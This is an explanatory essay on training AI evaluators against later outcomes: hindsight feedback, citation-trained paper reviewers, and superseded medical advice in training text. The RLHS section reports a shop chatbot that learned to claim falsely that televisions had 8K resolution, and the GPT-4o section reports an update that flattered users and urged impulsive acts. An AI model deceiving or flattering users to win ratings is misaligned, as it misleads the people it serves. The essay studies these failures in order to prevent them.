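People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. Their rating then depends on what they expect, so an adviser can raise the rating by making them too hopeful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from such ratings. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. The chatbot has a list of every product's features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

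A large language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers during training. It questioned the chatbot, made a choice, and then picked the better of two such conversations to produce a preference pair. Under immediate feedback, it compared the conversations without information about how the purchase had turned out. Under hindsight feedback, it first received information about whether the product had the feature. Liang and colleagues call the second procedure reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

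They also measured how much each customer really benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scores 0.8.

With immediate feedback, a chatbot based on Llama 2 received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to customers fell to −0.71. This means at least 71 percent of customers bought a product without the feature they wanted. The chatbot had learned to make false claims. In one conversation, it said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18.

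Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama 3. Each person used a chatbot trained with one kind of feedback, and rated it before and after learning whether the purchase had the required feature.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
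| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost equal ratings before the outcome and clearly different ratings after it. A developer who collected only the early ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one.

Hindsight feedback can help even when the simulated outcomes are inaccurate. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small base model as the simulator, the average benefit was still 0.12.

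They also derive how far ahead a simulation should look. Suppose each step into the future matters g times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step varies by at most 1. If the simulation stops after N further steps, its error in comparing two chatbots is at most

g^(N+1) / (1 − g).

With g = 0.9, the error can be as large as 9 if the simulation covers only the present step. Simulating 20 further steps reduces the maximum error to 1.1, and simulating 40 reduces it to 0.13. A short simulation is therefore enough only when the important consequences come early.

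The shop example is easy because the list of features already contains the outcome. A model that simulates the result of a drug trial, or the opinion of critics in twenty years, must rely on what people believe now. If doctors share a mistaken belief about a drug, the simulated trial will probably confirm it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages over a long period.

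### A ChatGPT update that test users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

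The thumbs-up ratings may not have caused the problem alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The case shows that a favourable first response can be a poor guide to quality, but it is weaker evidence that users changed their minds. OpenAI gave no figures showing that people who had liked the update came to dislike it. The company itself made the later judgment, after monitoring user feedback and internal signals for two days. Many more people were using the model by then than during the trial, so the difference between the two judgments may not be due to time alone.

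In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But long-term ratings have a selection problem, because people who dislike a product tend to stop using it and so stop rating it.

### Papers that nobody has cited yet

A paper may not receive its first important citation for years, whereas a shopper soon finds out whether a television has the right feature. At any given moment, many papers therefore have no outcome to record. If a dataset builder labels all of them as failures, the model learns to rate new papers as bad.

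*ReviewGuard* started with 10,253 papers that conferences had rejected and matched 2,365 of them to later publications. It had verified citation outcomes for only 91 of the other 7,888, and it left out the remaining 7,797 instead of counting them as failures. This avoids false labels but leaves an unrepresentative sample. Papers whose outcomes are easy to find may be unusually successful. Among the 91 papers, 22 percent had at least 29 citations, compared with 8.9 percent of the 2,365.

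Online advertisers have a similar problem. Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product next week, so a click without a purchase can't yet be counted as a failure. Delayed-feedback models handle this by separately estimating whether a click will ever lead to a purchase and how long purchases take.

For papers, let p be the probability that a paper will eventually be important, and let F be the share of important papers that have been recognized by its present age. The chance of seeing no recognition so far is 1 − pF. The chance that an unrecognized paper will still prove important is therefore

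p(1 − F) / (1 − pF).

Suppose p is 0.30 and recognition takes four years on average, with the same chance of arriving in each remaining year. The last column gives −ln(1 − pF), the training penalty for predicting 0.30 while the paper is unrecognized.

| Years without recognition | F | Chance that the paper will still prove important | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
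| 4 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

A new paper has no effect on training because its lack of recognition is uninformative. If it remains unrecognized, the penalty grows towards 0.36, the penalty from an ordinary "unimportant" label. Once a paper succeeds, it counts as a normal positive label, and the time it took helps to estimate F.

A developer can keep the early rating and use it as the starting value of p. In the invented conference described earlier, 20 percent of accepted papers and about 7 percent of rejected papers later proved important. Four years without recognition would lower those chances to about 8 and 3 percent, but the reviewers' decision would still be informative.

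Some advertising systems use a simpler method. They immediately record every click as a failure, then add a second record, marked as a success, if a purchase follows. Applied to 1,000 papers, of which 300 eventually succeed, this method produces 1,300 records, and 23 percent of them are successes. If b is that share, b / (1 − b) gives the true rate of 30 percent. The correction works only when the successes have had time to occur.

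These methods suit advertising better than scholarship. Advertisers see large numbers of purchases within days, so they can measure the delay accurately, and purchases usually aren't reversed. Scientists, by contrast, can come to reject a paper they once admired. Also, if the records cover only five years, a paper that will become famous after twenty looks the same as one that never will. The delay also varies by field. Citations to theoretical papers tend to be fewer and come later, according to *ReviewGuard*, so using a single estimate of F for all fields would label theoretical papers unsuccessful too soon.

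### Choosing the more cited of two papers

Comparing two papers of the same age avoids part of the problem, because both have had the same time to collect citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* to train a model called Scientific Judge. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, because the labels come from researchers' citations and nobody has to rate the papers.

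They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024, matching papers by subfield and approximate date. The citation counts in each pair differ by at least 8 and by at least 30 percent of the higher count, so counts of 20 and 12 would qualify, but 100 and 80 would not. About 83 percent of the pairs come from physics.

The model receives both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tong and colleagues tested each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that always picks the first paper would score zero, and one that guesses at random would score 25 percent. The smallest model scored 5.3 percent before training and 61.9 percent afterwards, so much of its gain probably came from learning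 to ignore the order.

The larger models are better evidence of what models can learn from citations. The table shows accuracy for the one based on Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
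| More citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Higher review score at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The 2025 papers are the most important test because they appeared after the training period. Tong and colleagues counted their citations on 22 July 2026. Qwen3 may have been trained on some of these papers before this training began, but accuracy also rose from 69.6 to 81.4 percent on 194 pairs posted after Qwen3's release.

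These tests used clearer cases than the training data. In the citation tests on the training period and on 2025, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, so accuracy on close pairs is probably lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training, scored 81.6 percent on the first test, too close to the trained model's 82.7 percent to show which is better.

Tong and colleagues checked whether their models were just recognizing well-known authors or popular topics. They built 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and 245 pairs with closely related content. Training improved the two main models' accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so neither explanation accounts for the whole gain. Models trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics, but by less.

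The result for ICLR review scores shows only that a model trained on citations agrees with reviewers about obvious cases. Tong and colleagues present it as evidence that the model's judgment carries over to other measures of quality, but they kept only papers with scores near the top or bottom, from confident reviewers who largely agreed. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Training on later outcomes is most useful when citations and reviewers' scores disagree, and this test contains few such cases, if any.

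They also used a small version of Scientific Judge as a reward model to train another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5 percent of the time. With a reward model that had not learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the experiment by Si and colleagues gives good reason not to trust ratings of untested proposals.

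### Rewarding a reviewer for matching citations

*ReviewGuard* first trains a seven-billion-parameter model, called the Expert model, to imitate reviewers, using 16,861 papers with their reviews and average scores. The researchers then train it further on 5,567 accepted papers, rewarding it when its rating matches later citations.

Let c be a paper's citation count and r the model's rating from 1 to 10. The target rating t is c/5, with a maximum of 10. The reward is

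10 − 1.8 × |r − t|, plus 4 if c is above 150 and r is at least 7.

A paper with 30 citations has a target rating of 6. Suppose the model writes four reviews of it that give ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their rewards are 6.4, 8.2, 10 and 6.4, which average 7.75. Training makes the reviews that gave 5 and 6 more likely, because their rewards are above average, and the other two less likely.

For a paper with 200 citations, the target is 10. A rating of 6 earns 2.8 and a rating of 7 earns 8.6, with the bonus accounting for 4 points of the difference. The formula strongly rewards the model for identifying the rare papers that become very influential. Apart from the bonus, it treats 50 citations the same as 5,000.

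The formula also ignores a paper's age. A 2018 paper with four citations and a 2025 paper with four citations both have a target of 0.8, although the newer paper has had almost no time to collect more. The researchers left out rejected papers with unknown outcomes, but they kept recent accepted papers, whose outcomes are also not yet known.

They tested the model on the 2,365 rejected papers that had later appeared elsewhere, which neither training stage used. The table gives the rank correlation between the ratings and later citations, where 1 means both put the papers in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

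| Rejected papers in the test | Number | Human reviewers | Expert model | After citation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most cited | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| All matched papers | 2,365 | – | – | 0.61 |
| From 2023 | 412 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| From 2024 and 2025 | 355 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| From 2025 only | 115 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The headline figure of 0.78 covers papers that the researchers selected by their later citations, which no editor could do in advance. The 0.61 for all matched papers is a better guide, though it leaves out rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere. The ratings also match citations less well for later years, partly because newer papers have had less time to be cited.

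Some of the figures are inconsistent. A random fifth of the 2,365 papers gave a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation for a sample of 473 should rarely differ from the whole group's 0.61 by more than about 0.06. Human reviewers' scores could hardly have a correlation of 0.49 with citations when, among the 1,000 most cited papers, the top tenth averaged 5.32 and the bottom tenth 5.06, with no steady trend in between. The comparison with human reviewers is therefore less reliable than it appears in the table.

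The model also missed most of the papers it was meant to find. Of the 211 rejected papers with at least 29 citations, it rated 20 (9.5 percent) at 7 or higher. Human reviewers had rated 1.4 percent that highly. One success was MMBench, a set of tests for models that handle images and text. Reviewers had scored it 5.25 on average, while the model rated it 7.70. It later received 1,618 citations.

Training on citations probably helped. When the researchers used a simpler method, training the Expert model on the same citation data to predict the target directly, its correlation on the top 1,000 rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The reward method raised it to 0.78. They ran each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In a small blind comparison, evaluators preferred the citation-trained model's reviews 52 percent of the time and the Expert model's 31 percent. However, they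 rated the citation-trained model's reviews slightly lower for factual accuracy, at 3.84 against 3.92 out of 5.

### What citing papers say

Citation counts don't distinguish between papers that others build on and papers that others refute. In *EchoReview*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart using the text around each citation. They took papers accepted by five AI conferences between 2020 and 2022, found later papers that cited them, and extracted each citing sentence and its neighbours.

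GPT-4o then sorted these passages into praise, criticism and neutral mentions. It discarded the neutral ones and rewrote the rest as review comments. If a later paper reported that a method became unstable on large datasets, for example, the comment would list this as a weakness. GPT-4o also searched the cited paper for passages that supported each comment and wrote out the reasoning. A second language model checked the result. This produced 16,306 examples, which the team used to train a seven-billion-parameter reviewer.

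Comments from citing papers preserve more of the later judgment than a number can. A developer could use a criticism of a paper's proof to correct its label for soundness without changing its label for influence. But this works only for papers that people discuss. Uncited papers receive no comments, and the team favoured highly cited papers from the start.

The tests provide little evidence about whether the comments are right. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the reviews. It gave the citation-trained reviewer the highest marks for evidence and coverage but lower marks for consistency than some general-purpose models. On 233 ICLR papers, human reviewers had not mentioned 55 percent of the weaknesses the citation-trained reviewer raised, compared with 26 percent for Gemini 3. Zhang and colleagues describe these extra criticisms as early warnings of problems that appear only with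 long use. Some may be, but the 55 percent would also include any mistaken criticisms that humans had not made. A better test would check each criticism against what later researchers found.

The team also trained a version using only citations from the first 500 days after a paper appeared. The language model that compared the two versions' reviews picked those from the version with no time limit 52.7 percent of the time, which is close to even. Including later citations made the reviews broader but less specific and consistent. The restricted version also had less training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of waiting for later citations.

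### Attention, and how long to wait

Critics of citation labels object that citations measure attention, and the systems' results partly support them. Scientific Judge was trained only on citations, but it improved by 8 points at predicting which paper had received more attention in news stories, blogs and social media. The *ReviewGuard* model did nearly as well with only a title and abstract (0.74) as it did with part of the main text added (0.78). A title and abstract give the topic and the claims but seldom show whether the experiments were sound.

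*ReviewGuard* accepts much of this. It calls citations a "noisy attention proxy" and doesn't present the ratings as measures of rigour or novelty. It compared each paper with others from the same area and year. On the top 1,000, this lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.73, so differences between fields and years explain only a small part of it. Neither this check nor the ones in Scientific Judge can rule out the appeal of a fashionable method or a well-written abstract within one field.

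How serious the objection is depends on what the label is for. If an editor wants to predict which papers other researchers will use, citations measure that fairly directly, and attention is part of what the editor wants to predict. But if the label is meant to show whether a result is true, a highly cited mistake would train the model to rate a false result highly. A successful replication would be a better label for that purpose, though far fewer papers have one.

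Another objection is that a citation count taken after a year is itself an early judgment. Tong and colleagues define impact as the total citations a paper will ever receive, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in Scientific Judge's test when those papers were between about seven and nineteen months old. People who cite a paper within a year mostly belong to the same research community as its reviewers and may share their errors. If everyone in a field overrates a method, reviewers will accept papers about it and their colleagues will cite them.

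Church and colleagues found that early citation counts predict somewhat later ones, so a one-year count is a reasonable substitute when the aim is to predict the next few years. Their finding does not establish that it predicts the next twenty. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers with few early citations become highly influential, and suggest modelling how citations change over time.

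A dataset can at least avoid presenting an early citation count as a final verdict. The label for a pair of papers can record that paper A had more citations than paper B on 22 July 2026, when both were a year old. Unlike a label that records only that A is better, this lets a developer update the label in 2031, or use the pairs that changed order to estimate how often one-year counts are misleading.

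Outcome labels also become less trustworthy once an evaluator's scores influence how many readers a paper gets. *ReviewGuard* warns that a low score could reduce a paper's citations in this way. It recommends against using its score to accept or reject papers, and says the score should remain an optional signal that editors can overrule. Even then, developers would need some papers that editors had handled without seeing the score, because the score could have influenced the citations of all the others.

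## Whether to delete, keep or date superseded judgments

Outcome labels can correct the ratings that a developer collects, but they don't change the old text used in the first stage of a language model's training. That text contains *superseded judgments*, which later judges have reversed but which remain in books, articles and web pages. For example, by 2018 a medical society had withdrawn its 2010 advice to consider pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis. A model may be trained on both the old advice and the new. Its developers can delete the old advice, keep it as it is, or mark it with its date.

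### Why old judgments persist

People have had longer to copy older judgments. Suppose websites publish ten pages a year that repeat the current verdict on a treatment, and nobody takes old pages down. If one verdict stood from 2000 to 2018, 180 pages would repeat it. By 2026 there would be 80 pages repeating the new verdict, so 69 percent of the pages would still give the old one. The two counts would not be equal until 2036.

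*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) studied the problem in medicine using reviews from Cochrane, an organization that gathers the trials on a question and updates many of its reviews as new evidence appears. They built a dataset, MedRevQA, by having a language model turn 16,501 reviews into questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for a third of them (512). Those 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, whose labels two annotators checked by hand.

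Most of these changes were not outright contradictions. The totals for the old and new verdicts imply that 115 questions, or 7.5 percent of those Cochrane reviewed more than once, switched between supported and refuted. Another 237 went from insufficient evidence to a firm answer, and 160 went the other way. In 2011, for instance, a review called for larger studies of long-term antibiotics to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly, but the 2011 verdict was fair given the evidence at the time.

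Vladika and colleagues also searched for the reviews' titles in Dolma, an open collection of training text used for the OLMo 2 model. The average number of times a title appeared fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. Models' scores showed a similar pattern, with the average over five models lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year.

On the 512 changed questions, eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time. But picking one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33 percent of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, mostly by small margins. The models often failed to give the current verdict, but these results are only weak evidence that they had learned the old one instead.

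### What an earlier guideline recommended

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on TempoMed-Bench, which has 721 multiple-choice questions. They built it from successive guidelines from the same organization on the same topic. The choices include the newer guideline's recommendation, the older one's, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

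Models' accuracy declined gradually as guidance became more recent. If the training cutoff were the only cause, accuracy would hold steady until that date and then drop sharply. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text, which fits the counts of Cochrane titles.

They then changed the year in each question to ask what the earlier guideline had recommended. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly answered 79.7 percent of the questions about current guidelines but only 37.7 percent of those about earlier ones. The models they compared were between 25 and 54 percent as accurate on earlier guidelines as on current ones.

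Models do better on older guidance that is still in force, but worse on earlier versions that have been replaced. A 2012 guideline that is still in force has been repeated for fourteen years with no conflicting version. A guideline that a society replaced in 2012 appears alongside its successor, and many copies of either one don't mention the years it covered. A model can therefore have read both without learning which applied when.

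Anyone who judges old medical records by current guidelines can mistake accepted treatment for an error. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, for example, changed its treatment guidelines between 2018 and 2024 as new drugs became available, so a doctor who applied the 2024 guideline to a 2019 prescription could misjudge it.

Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right date in 3.6 percent of cases, and in 78 percent its answers followed no recognizable pattern. The test is strict, since one stray answer among 54 could break the pattern. The researchers also tested two search tools. The better one raised GPT-5's accuracy on earlier guidelines, but only to 51.9 percent, and the other lowered its accuracy on current ones by about 3 points. In one failure,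 the model found the right guideline but also retrieved documents that may have conflicted with it.

### Noticing a revision without applying all of it

Models can also mishandle a revision when they are given the new guidance. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 revised recommendations. Each model was given the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, and asked to write the updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers on two main measures. An answer *recognizes* the revision if it reflects the direction or meaning of the change, and *fully incorporates* it if it includes every clinically important part.

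In an invented example, an old guideline recommends 10 mg of a drug a day for all adults with a certain condition. The new one lowers the dose to 5 mg and excludes people with kidney disease. If a model recommends "5 mg a day for adults", its answer includes the new dose but omits the exclusion. The answer looks up to date but could harm a patient with kidney disease.

The strongest of the 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0 percent of the revisions and fully incorporated 77.9 percent. The gap between the two rates was wider for every other model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recognized 90.8 percent and fully incorporated 58.5 percent.

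Outdated advice explains only a small part of this. Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate about 41 percent of the revisions but kept outdated advice in only 5.9 percent of its answers. When Zeng and colleagues told it to put the new evidence first, the share of answers with outdated advice fell to 4.3 percent, while full incorporation barely changed. The answers that fell short usually left out details or got them wrong. The instructions may have contributed, because they called for a concise answer while the measure required every important component.

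Two physicians checked 300 of the small model's answers and judged 144 of them incomplete. They considered 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect, so more than half of the incomplete answers were still consistent with the new guidance.

### Three policies for the training text

The table applies each policy to the advice on pentoxifylline.

| Policy | What the model would read | State of the evidence |
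|---|---|---|
| Delete | At most the 2018 advice | Researchers have tested removal after training; filtering out superseded judgments beforehand is mainly a proposal |
| Keep everything | Both pieces of advice, in proportion to the number of copies | Common practice, which tests of existing models measure indirectly |
| Date and link | The 2010 advice with its year, a pointer to the 2018 advice and the reason for the change | Researchers have tested dates, mostly on simple facts; links are a proposal |

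Deletion is most attractive when old advice could injure someone. But the text that overturns a judgment usually describes it too, so a filter strict enough to catch every favourable mention of pentoxifylline would probably also remove some reports of the trials that discredited it. A patient whose doctor still prescribes the drug could then ask the model about it and get no explanation of why the advice changed. Deleting all favourable text about hormone therapy after the 2002 trial would also have removed still-valid advice about its separate use for hot flashes.

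Removing a claim after training, which researchers call unlearning, is harder than deleting text. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried it on claims from computer science, medical and retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim and split them into two sets with different wording, then trained a model to stop answering one set and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, the model should have failed both sets.

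One method was tested on OLMo 3, an open model, with questions about claims from retracted papers. It lowered the share of exact answers from 88 to 45 percent on the questions used in training, but only from 85 to 78 percent on the other set, so the model still had most of the knowledge. Another method, applied to Llama 3, lowered accuracy to 33 percent on the first set and 13 percent on the second. But the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65 to 51 percent, so it had lost much more than the retracted claims.

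Keeping everything avoids these losses, and the dataset builder doesn't have to decide which judgments have been overturned. It also works better than one might expect from the page counts. On TempoMed-Bench questions about current guidance, GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation only 15 percent of the time. But the number of copies can decide the answer, and copies aren't independent evidence, as with the endoscopy society's borrowed advice on antibiotics.

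In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting statements attributed to different sources. The models generally favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse that preference. The repetition was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of repetition during training.

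Under the third policy, a dataset builder might add this note to the old advice: "In 2010 the society suggested considering pentoxifylline, citing one trial. By 2018 it had withdrawn the suggestion, after nine more trials found no improvement in short-term survival." The note preserves both judgments and the reason for the change, but it helps only if the model learns to use the date and the link.

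### Whether models learn to use dates

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a model on news from 2010 to 2018 with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage. They tested it on facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. Adding dates to otherwise identical training raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100 for the years covered and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two years after. These gains are small, though larger models gained more.

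Dhingra and colleagues also trained a separate model for each year. Together these models had nine times as many parameters as the single model with dates, but they scored slightly lower on changing facts. *TiMoE* (2025) extends this approach by training an expert for each period and using only the experts for periods up to the question's date.

The order of the training text matters too. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated records about 25,000 invented people from 2000 to 2024, with details such as each person's employer. When the records were dated and shuffled, the model could answer questions about all periods. When each person's records came in chronological order, with the same dates, it did well on the latest period but forgot the earlier ones.

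A model learns to use the year only when this improves its predictions. Suppose half the records about a drug recommend it, half advise against it, and the year determines which. In shuffled text, a model that ignores the year can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.50, for a penalty of 0.69 per record, while using the year can bring the penalty close to zero. In chronological text, neighbouring records nearly always agree, so the model can do almost as well by repeating the latest answer.

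Zhao and Zhu then shuffled the older records and kept the recent ones in order. This was the only arrangement that gave high accuracy both on dated questions about the past and on undated questions about the present. Users need something close to this for superseded judgments, with current advice given by default and earlier advice on request. When Zhao and Zhu applied the same arrangement to Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter Google model already trained on ordinary text, its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42 to 98 percent. But an employer's name is much simpler to date than a medical recommendation, which may have several conditions and change only in part.

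Adding a date to the prompt does not replace this training. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's administrative reform, cites earlier studies in which doing so mostly brought small gains.

Experiments with other labels suggest that dating judgments could make a model worse at answering undated questions. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, which sped up training, then left the addresses out of the last phase so that the model would also work without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that addresses helped a model learn faster. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels can make a model worse at working out the context from a short prompt. Most people who ask about a drug write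 a short question and don't give a year, so dated training text should probably include some undated passages.

A label that marks a judgment as wrong may have little effect. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small model on insecure code marked "do not use". The model then produced such code 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent after training on the same kind of code without the warning. This was one experiment on code, and larger models may behave differently. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), labeling training documents as false weakened a model's belief only in egregious falsehoods. Superseded medical advice is rarely egregious, since the profession once found it reasonable.

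These results favor stating the new judgment and the reason for it over only marking the old one as superseded. No experiment appears to have tested training text that links old judgments to new ones in this way. ChronoEvo comes closest, because its prompts put the old recommendation beside evidence from the new guideline. Models nearly always recognized the change, but they lost detail, so a linked record should state the new recommendation in full.

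### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper online with a notice, but copies elsewhere may not have one. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models had training data that ran to at least mid-2024 and could not search online. They described 82 to 88 percent of the papers as not retracted. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it.

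The models did much better when the notice was part of the paper. Thelwall's comparison set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. Three papers is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that a dataset builder should attach the notice to every copy of a retracted paper rather than rely on the model to connect the paper with a notice elsewhere in the training data.

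The reason for the retraction also matters. A paper with invented data is not evidence for its claims, so there is a good case for removing it from a collection of sound research. A plagiarized paper may still report true results. Even fabricated claims can be worth mentioning in training text. Paul and colleagues give the example of "Bixonimania", a made-up disease that models have treated as real. A model that had never read the name could not tell a worried user that someone invented it.

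### Old reviews of books and films

The case for keeping superseded judgments is strongest in the arts. A hostile review from 1952 still records what the critic saw and what critics of the time valued, even if everyone now admires the film. If a dataset builder deleted such reviews, a model would learn that the film had always been admired, and a historian who asked it about the film's first reception would get a false answer.

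*Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) trained models on historical newspaper passages with the year in front of each. When the word before "Majesty" was missing from a passage marked 1860, the model filled in "her", which was right for Queen Victoria. A model trained on dated reviews might similarly describe a novel as critics of a given decade saw it, though a standard of taste is far harder to learn than a pronoun.

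Old reviews are also easy to misdate. *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022) notes that the recorded date may be wrong for documents that first appeared on paper and went online later. If a negative review from 1952 is dated 2005 because it was digitized that year, the model will learn that critics still disliked the film in 2005, when they had changed their minds long before.

Links need different wording in the arts. A medical society can replace its own recommendation, but a later critic has no authority to replace an earlier critic's review. Marking the 1952 review as "superseded" would present a change of taste as the correction of a mistake. Judgments of Botticelli would have been marked the same way when his reputation fell in the century after Vasari, and again when it recovered. A dated list of later judgments, including any that agree with the first, is more accurate.

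Developers can keep an old judgment in the training text without rewarding a model for repeating it. A preference pair that favours an answer recommending pentoxifylline needs a new label, even if the 2010 advice stays in the text as history. A pair based on what critics thought of two films in 1952 can keep its label, as long as the question asks what critics thought at the time.

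## Testing AI evaluators against later verdicts

Developers can use soft labels, outcome labels and dated text to make a model's judgments last longer. To learn whether these methods work, they have to test the finished evaluator. The usual test counts how often the evaluator agrees with human raters on cases it has not seen, so it scores higher when it shares their errors.

In this invented example, reviewers rate ten papers. Ten years later, researchers have reversed one of the ratings, for paper 7.

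| Paper | Reviewers | Ten years later | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 3 | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| 4 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 5 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 6 | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 7 | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| 8 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 9 | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 10 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

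Evaluators X and Y each match the reviewers on nine of the ten papers, so both score 90 percent on the usual test. Y agrees with the later verdict on all ten papers, and X on eight. X's two errors include the only paper whose rating changed. An evaluator that copied the reviewers exactly would score 100 percent on the usual test and beat Y.

If later judges reverse a share q of the ratings, an evaluator that always matched the later verdicts would agree with the original raters only 1 − q of the time. With q = 0.30, agreement would be 70 percent, and a developer who chose evaluators by their agreement with the original raters would probably discard this one. Agreement is still the right test for a developer who wants to know what people prefer now.

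### One set of papers, three rankings

In October 2026, Huang and Zhou compared five ways of getting a review score from a language model. Most of their results come from GPT-4o mini, the small model that did worse than chance at picking out prominent ICLR papers. It read only titles and abstracts. In direct rating, it scored each paper separately. In group rating, it scored five papers together. In Elo rating, it chose the better of two papers, about ten times per paper, and Huang and Zhou updated the scores as chess federations do for players. Of the other two methods, one showed it similar papers with known scores and the other used a tournament.

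For the 126 ICLR 2025 papers mentioned earlier, human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.568 with citations over 17 months, compared with 0.380 for the best model method, group rating.

| Method | Correlation with reviewers' scores | Correlation with citations | Correlation with citations, adjusted for reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.353 | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| Direct rating | 0.293 | 0.238 | 0.090 |
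| Group rating | 0.242 | 0.380 | 0.304 |

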